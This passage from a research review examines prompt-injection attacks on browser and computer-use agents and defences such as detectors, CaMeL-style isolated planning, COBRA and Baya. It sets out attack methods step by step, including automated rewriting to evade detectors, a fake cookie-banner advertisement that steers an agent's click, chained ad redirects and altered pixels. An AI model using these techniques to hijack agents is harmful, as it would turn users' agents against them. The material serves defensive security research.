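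Published detection rates fall when the attacker can respond to the defence. Liu, Wang and colleagues rewrote hostile posts by hand to remove the explicit instructions while keeping their intent. The detection rate of PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o whether a text contains a malicious instruction, fell from 70.2% to 35.7%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues automated the revision and tested it with and without BrowseSafe-Guard. Their attacker tries the original text on an agent in a sandbox. If it fails, one model examines the run to find out why and another rewrites the text, for up to 64 attempts. The agent used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and read pages as text. When the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice that it had been blocked. The results over 1,024 tasks, in per cent, were:

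| Defence | Attack succeeds with original text | Within 8 attempts | Within 64 attempts | User's tasks completed on clean pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 78.9 | 93.6 | 97.9 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4 | 60.4 | 84.2 | 91.2 |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the original hostile pages, but the revised attacks still succeeded on 84.2% of tasks. Nearly all of those successes came from pages that the detector had let through. The detector did raise the attacker's average number of attempts from about 10 to 17. It helped more when the attacker wanted to change something, such as a file or message, reducing success on those goals from 82.1% to 66.7%.

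As with MobileProbe, the attacker could rehearse on the user's exact task, which few real attackers can do. The underlying model also affects the attack's success rate. Without a detector, the same method succeeded on 30.7% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 65.2% against GPT-5.5. The test used text pages, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could evade the screenshot detector.

### Harmless icons and late changes

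None of these studies tested decoy icons, which contain no instructions, but *WAInjectBench* includes similar attacks. Text detectors caught between 0% and 8% of hostile text that gave no explicit instruction. For screenshots with nearly invisible pixel changes, the combined image detectors caught about 12% to 13%, which was lower than their false-alarm rate on harmless screenshots.

SnapGuard would probably also miss a decoy icon, because it looks for unusually smooth screens and an icon's edges make parts of the screen less smooth. Training a detector on pairs of clean and attacked pages doesn't solve the problem either, because in use the detector has no clean version of the page to compare with. Worked examples could make an agent distrust unfamiliar icons, but it would then hesitate over many genuine ones.

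None of these defences catches a change to the screen made after the screenshot. BrowseSafe-Guard finishes its inspection in about 0.2 seconds, before the agent starts reasoning, and LaSM and worked examples only improve a decision based on that same screenshot.

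## Defences that plan before looking at the screen

With filters and training, the same model still reads hostile content and chooses the next action. Isolation divides these jobs between two models. A trusted planner writes the plan from the user's request alone and receives nothing from the screen. A second, quarantined model reads the screen, which may contain hostile content, but it only answers narrow questions, such as where a button is, and cannot change the plan.

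The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL, a later system for tool-calling agents, built on it. CaMeL's planner writes a short program, and ordinary software runs it. Each value in the program carries a label recording where it came from and who may read it. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted and send the summary to Alice. The program fetches the article, has the quarantined model summarise it and sends the result to Alice. An order in the article to forward the user's files to a stranger might spoil the summary, but the program has no step that forwards files.

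### Writing every branch in advance

Planning before looking is harder when the agent works through a screen. The planner has no information about whether a browser is open, where the buttons are or whether a pop-up will appear, and each step seems to depend on the result of the last.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue that these situations are predictable enough to plan for. Their planner writes one complete program before the agent looks at the screen, with a branch for each situation it anticipates. The program works in three repeated steps:

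1. **Observe.** The vision model describes the screen, or the program reads the list of page elements.
2. **Verify.** A quarantined model compares the description with a condition that the planner wrote, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and answers OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. **Act.** The program takes the branch for that answer. If the branch contains a click, the vision model supplies the coordinates of the element that the planner described.

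One request was to browse the natural products database. GPT-5's plan first checked whether the screen showed a website, an empty browser tab or the desktop, and had separate instructions for each. It also included a web search in case the site's own search failed, and four descriptions of a cookie button. Plans for computer use averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

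The planner fixes which operations can run, in what order and under what conditions, so text on the screen cannot add a step. Foerster and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested this design against 51 injection attacks from OS-Harm, and it stopped all of them.

The guarantee does not cover the values the vision model supplies. If the plan is to click "Accept", the agent clicks wherever the vision model locates that button. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) object in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that a fixed program therefore doesn't determine what a click will do. The agent can still click a decoy icon, and the screen can still change before the click arrives. CaMeL can restrict values through rules based on its labels, but Foerster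 and colleagues left these rules out, partly because such rules are hard to apply to clicks.

### How much of the agent's ability remains

Foerster and colleagues report that isolation retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld and improves small models by up to 19%. Both figures give the isolated agent more attempts than the ordinary one. The table shows the number of tasks solved:

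| Tasks | Ordinary agent, one attempt | Isolated agent, one attempt | Isolated agent, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 339 tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 51 | 77 (three attempts) |
| 76 tasks that OpenCUA-32B had solved | 76 | 22 | 48 (five attempts) |
| 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved | 109 | 31 | 62 (five attempts) |

The 57% figure is Claude's result, 62 out of 109 tasks. With one attempt, the isolated version solved only 28% of those tasks. The 28% is probably somewhat too low, because ordinary Claude would also fail some of them on a second run, and the isolated version may solve others that ordinary Claude missed. The 19% is a relative increase for UI-TARS, from 24.4% to 29.0% of tasks, and both percentages include 30 tasks that count as solved by default. With one attempt each, isolation lowered the number of tasks UI-TARS solved from 60 to 51.

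Extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked and undo the effects of the others. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge the need to identify the successful attempt and describe results over several attempts as an upper bound.

The planner mattered much more than the vision model. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved alone, isolated agents that used UI-TARS, OpenCUA or Claude for vision solved 39, 40 and 41 respectively within five attempts. When the researchers compared nine planners on 17 tasks, the agent solved 12 with GPT-5's plans, ten with Grok 4's and between four and six with each of the others'. The planner's instructions also mattered a lot. The isolated agent solved 35 of the 60 tasks within three attempts when the instructions included the three-step method and ready-made routines for common situations, but only 11 without them.

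### A fake cookie banner

The ready-made routines also make plans easier for an attacker to predict. Almost every plan for a browser task includes a step that accepts cookies, so an attacker can buy an advertising slot and design the advertisement to look like a cookie banner. The attack then works as follows:

1. The program asks what is on the page, and the vision model reports a cookie banner.
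2. The condition "a cookie banner is visible" is met, so the program takes the branch that accepts cookies.
3. The program asks for the position of the "Accept" button, and the vision model returns a point inside the advertisement.
4. The agent clicks there, and the attacker's website opens.

The advertisement contains no instruction to the agent, and the program runs exactly as the planner wrote it. Foerster and colleagues call this attack branch steering, which means deceiving an agent's perception so that the agent takes the attacker's preferred branch of a legitimate plan.

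Advertising networks often check where an advertisement leads. An attacker can get around this by linking the first fake banner to a harmless website with laxer checks and placing a second fake banner there that links to the attacker's site. The plan has the agent look for cookie banners on each new page, and the planner cannot specify which pages to trust because it receives no information about where the agent is.

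The harm an attacker can do depends on what the plan already contains. One false answer is enough to redirect the agent or make its task fail. To steal money, the attacker needs a plan that already makes a payment and at least two false answers that fit together, such as the positions of the recipient field and the "Confirm" button. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan that both reads something and sends something. Foerster and colleagues drew these conclusions from reasoning about plans, without testing attacks on payments or data.

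### Asking another model to check

Foerster and colleagues tested two checks on the vision model's answers. In the first, another model compares the answer with the page's element list. The second adds a check of the screenshot by a model from a different company.

The first check flagged six of ten attacks that used a static advertisement, although the paper's main text says this check blocks them. The element list labels a static advertisement "Advertisement", which helps the checker detect the attack. Advertisers who can supply their own HTML can replace that label with the text of a cookie banner. The second check flagged five of ten attacks that did this.

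Both checks also stopped legitimate work. Each raised a false alarm on three of eight Chrome tasks over five attempts per task, usually because it classified a real cookie banner as fake. Isolation alone used 1.88 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent, and adding the second check raised this to 6.57 times.

Some attacks failed simply because the plan searched the element list specifically for a button, and a static advertisement contains only an image and a link. Foerster and colleagues suggest that narrower searches like this could be a better defence.

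Altered pixels could also evade both checks. Changing the pixels of a blank banner on a drugs.com page made UI-TARS choose the link to a drug called Rhapsido instead of the natural products database, and write that the drug was a natural product. The click landed outside the advertisement and the explanation fitted the request, so neither check flagged the action. This was a single demonstration, and it required access to the model's weights.

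### Limiting where each branch can lead

Zingrillo and colleagues expect the vision model to be wrong sometimes, so they built COBRA to limit the consequences. They define data-flow integrity as the property that untrusted data cannot determine which permitted branch the agent takes or set important values such as a payment's recipient. In practice, COBRA enforces a slightly weaker property, because hostile data can still determine a branch or fill in a value as long as the result stays within limits that the planner set in advance.

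The planner writes the program and then specifies which websites, operations and values each branch permits. While the program runs, a component called the Branch Resolution Hub tracks the active branch and checks the vision model's answers against that branch's limits. A nested branch inherits the limits of the branch that contains it, and its own permissions end when the agent leaves it.

Two proxies, programs that outgoing traffic must pass through, apply these limits. One checks web requests, and the other checks calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for services to offer tools to AI models. Unlike a click, a request specifies a destination and often an operation. In the cookie example, the agent would still click the fake banner, but the proxy would block the request to the attacker's website. If the plan permits a request with a price of $40, the proxy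 blocks one for $80.

How precise these limits can be depends on the information the planner has about the website. If the user has approved a list of the site's operations, which Zingrillo and colleagues call an agent sitemap, COBRA can, for example, permit posting a comment and block everything else. Without a sitemap, it can only restrict which websites the agent contacts.

### STEER-Bench with each protection on and off

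Zingrillo and colleagues created STEER-Bench to find out which parts of COBRA stop which attacks. It has 101 tasks, including bank transfers and changes to medical doses, and 199 attack trials. They ran each attack against the full system and again with one protection switched off. They also ran 74 of the trials on two other agents, the earlier isolated design and UI-TARS working alone. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

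| Protection tested | Trials | All on | This one off | Earlier isolated agent | UI-TARS alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values in web requests | 26 | 0 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Destinations of web requests | 24 | 0 | 100 | 88 | 92 |
| Checks on tool calls | 15 | 0 | 67 | not tested | not tested |
| Shared limits for web and tools | 72 | 0 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Trusted sources for important values | 33 | 0 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
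| Detection of altered site or tool descriptions | 5 | 0 | 80 | not tested | not tested |
| Separation of plan and screen | 9 | 0 | 67 | 89 | 89 |
| Permissions that expire | 10 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Limits across nested branches | 5 | 0 | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Switching off any one of COBRA's protections let some attacks through, which is good evidence that each contributes. It wrongly blocked four of 138 legitimate runs, all in the tests of expiring permissions and nested branches.

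The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if its harmful action breaks the limits in force at that moment and reaches a proxy. The 0% therefore shows that COBRA enforces its limits, but it doesn't measure harm within them. Zingrillo and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot adapt to the plan, whereas Foerster and colleagues let the attacker predict it approximately.

The 89% for the earlier isolated agent in the test of plan and screen separation is puzzling, because these attacks are meant to add an action outside the plan, which the design is supposed to make impossible. A diverted click may have triggered the forbidden operation without adding a step to the program, but the paper doesn't explain the result.

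In a test on WASP, COBRA without sitemaps blocked all five attacks that contacted another website, but none of the 14 that used a forbidden operation on a permitted website. In one of the 14, the user wants to comment on a GitLab issue and the attack tries to add a key that gives access to the project. With sitemaps, COBRA blocked all 19. Two further attacks depended on the meaning of a comment's text, which the proxy cannot judge. The test seems to concern the proxy alone, since a fixed plan should already stop injected text from adding an operation. The result still matters for branch steering, because a diverted click can land on the wrong button on a permitted website.

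### What COBRA costs

Zingrillo and colleagues measured task completion on 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, with up to five attempts per task:

| Models | Ordinary agent | COBRA | Cost per task, ordinary agent | Cost per task, COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles | 51.0% | 38.8% | $0.29 | $0.63 |
| Kimi K2.5 in both roles | 42.1% | 25.5% | $0.08 | $0.13 |
| UI-TARS, with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 23.5% | 36.8% | run locally | $0.33 |

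The first two rows are the fairest measure of how much the protection reduces task completion, because each row uses the same model for everything in both columns. Sonnet 5 completed about a quarter fewer tasks under COBRA, and Kimi K2.5 about two-fifths fewer. The gain in the last row comes from adding GPT-5 to a much smaller model. The prices are not directly comparable, since the ordinary agent's prices cover one attempt and COBRA's cover all the attempts it needed.

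COBRA also completed 36 of the 86 tasks that both it and the earlier isolated agent attempted, while the earlier agent completed 22. But the earlier agent had three attempts per task and no MCP tools, so the difference is weak evidence of how good the plans were.

COBRA can write five plans and merge them into one before starting, to reduce the need for repeated attempts. This raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105, at a cost of $0.59 per task.

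### Replacing clicks with named operations

Piet and colleagues propose avoiding ambiguous clicks by planning with named operations, such as "search products" or "add to cart". Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built an agent of this kind called Baya. They wrote a set of operations for each website by hand. Some operations call the site's programming interface, and others run a fixed browser script. No vision model chooses where to click, so a banner that imitates a cookie notice cannot mislead one into clicking it.

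Across three models, Baya completed an average of 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks, compared with 55.1% for agents that used only the browser and 66.7% for agents that could also call the same operations as Baya. It was slower and more expensive, at 327 seconds and $0.70 per task, compared with 60 seconds and $0.16 for the browser-only agents.

On WASP, attacks had a 0% success rate against Baya, compared with averages of 25.5% and 16.2% for the other agents. Those averages count attacks that influenced the agent at some point. The rate of completed attacks was zero in all settings except one, where it was 5.6%. The results therefore show that Baya resists diversion, but completed attacks were too rare to show much reduction in completed harm. Chow and colleagues also exclude attacks that change the outcome without adding an operation, such as a seller's text that persuades the agent to buy a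 counterfeit.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) keeps the live page but shows the model one element at a time, so that the text of one element cannot affect decisions about another. A decoy can still lead the agent away from the part of the page it needs, which may make the task fail but gives the agent no new permissions.

### Tasks that cannot be planned ahead

A user might ask an agent to read an email from the boss and follow the instructions in it. No planner can write those steps without seeing the email, and Foerster and colleagues accept that isolation does not work for such tasks.

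Piet and colleagues argue that few tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through. Six annotators examined 860 WebArena tasks and judged that a fixed program could complete 81% of them. They judged that the other 19% also needed a model to interpret text while the program ran, but that none needed a new plan. The annotators assumed that every website had a complete and trusted programming interface, but few websites have one. WebArena's tasks are also self-contained requests, so they are weak evidence of how often real users give agents open-ended tasks that require replanning.

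Fixed plans can fail on simpler tasks too. If the user mistypes "furniture" as "furnture", the program may search for the misspelt word, find nothing and stop, while an ordinary agent would notice and try again. Foerster and colleagues expect better planners to anticipate more of these problems. GPT-5's results partly support this, but Sonnet 5's losses under COBRA show that a strong recent model still fails to plan for many situations.

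The other replies involve the user. COBRA prompts the user for any important missing values before it starts, and nothing on the screen can trigger a question later. Chow and colleagues suggest that when a plan fails, the agent should explain the problem and let the user write a new request. Piet and colleagues would also let the agent return to the ordinary loop with reduced permissions, such as read-only access, if the user confirms it. This exposes the agent to injection again and depends on the user's judgement.

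### Dependence on permitted destinations

COBRA's stronger protection requires sitemaps, which websites rarely publish. Zingrillo and colleagues propose MESA, a program that explores a website and drafts a sitemap for the owner to review and the user to approve. Its uncorrected drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 website tasks from OSWorld-MCP and 18 of 26 Reddit tasks from WebArena. Piet and colleagues warn that hostile text on a website could corrupt a description generated this way, so the review is part of the defence. Zingrillo and colleagues also doubt that all owners will cooperate, since some depend on advertising shown to human visitors.

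Even a complete sitemap covers only what appears in a request. If a shop's checkout request lists the items but not the total, COBRA has to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement or review might display a false one. Desktop software is harder to protect, because an email program can send messages over a protocol that neither proxy inspects, and a word processor can write directly to the disk. For those actions, COBRA's only protection is the fixed plan, so a diverted click can still have the full effect of whatever button it lands on.
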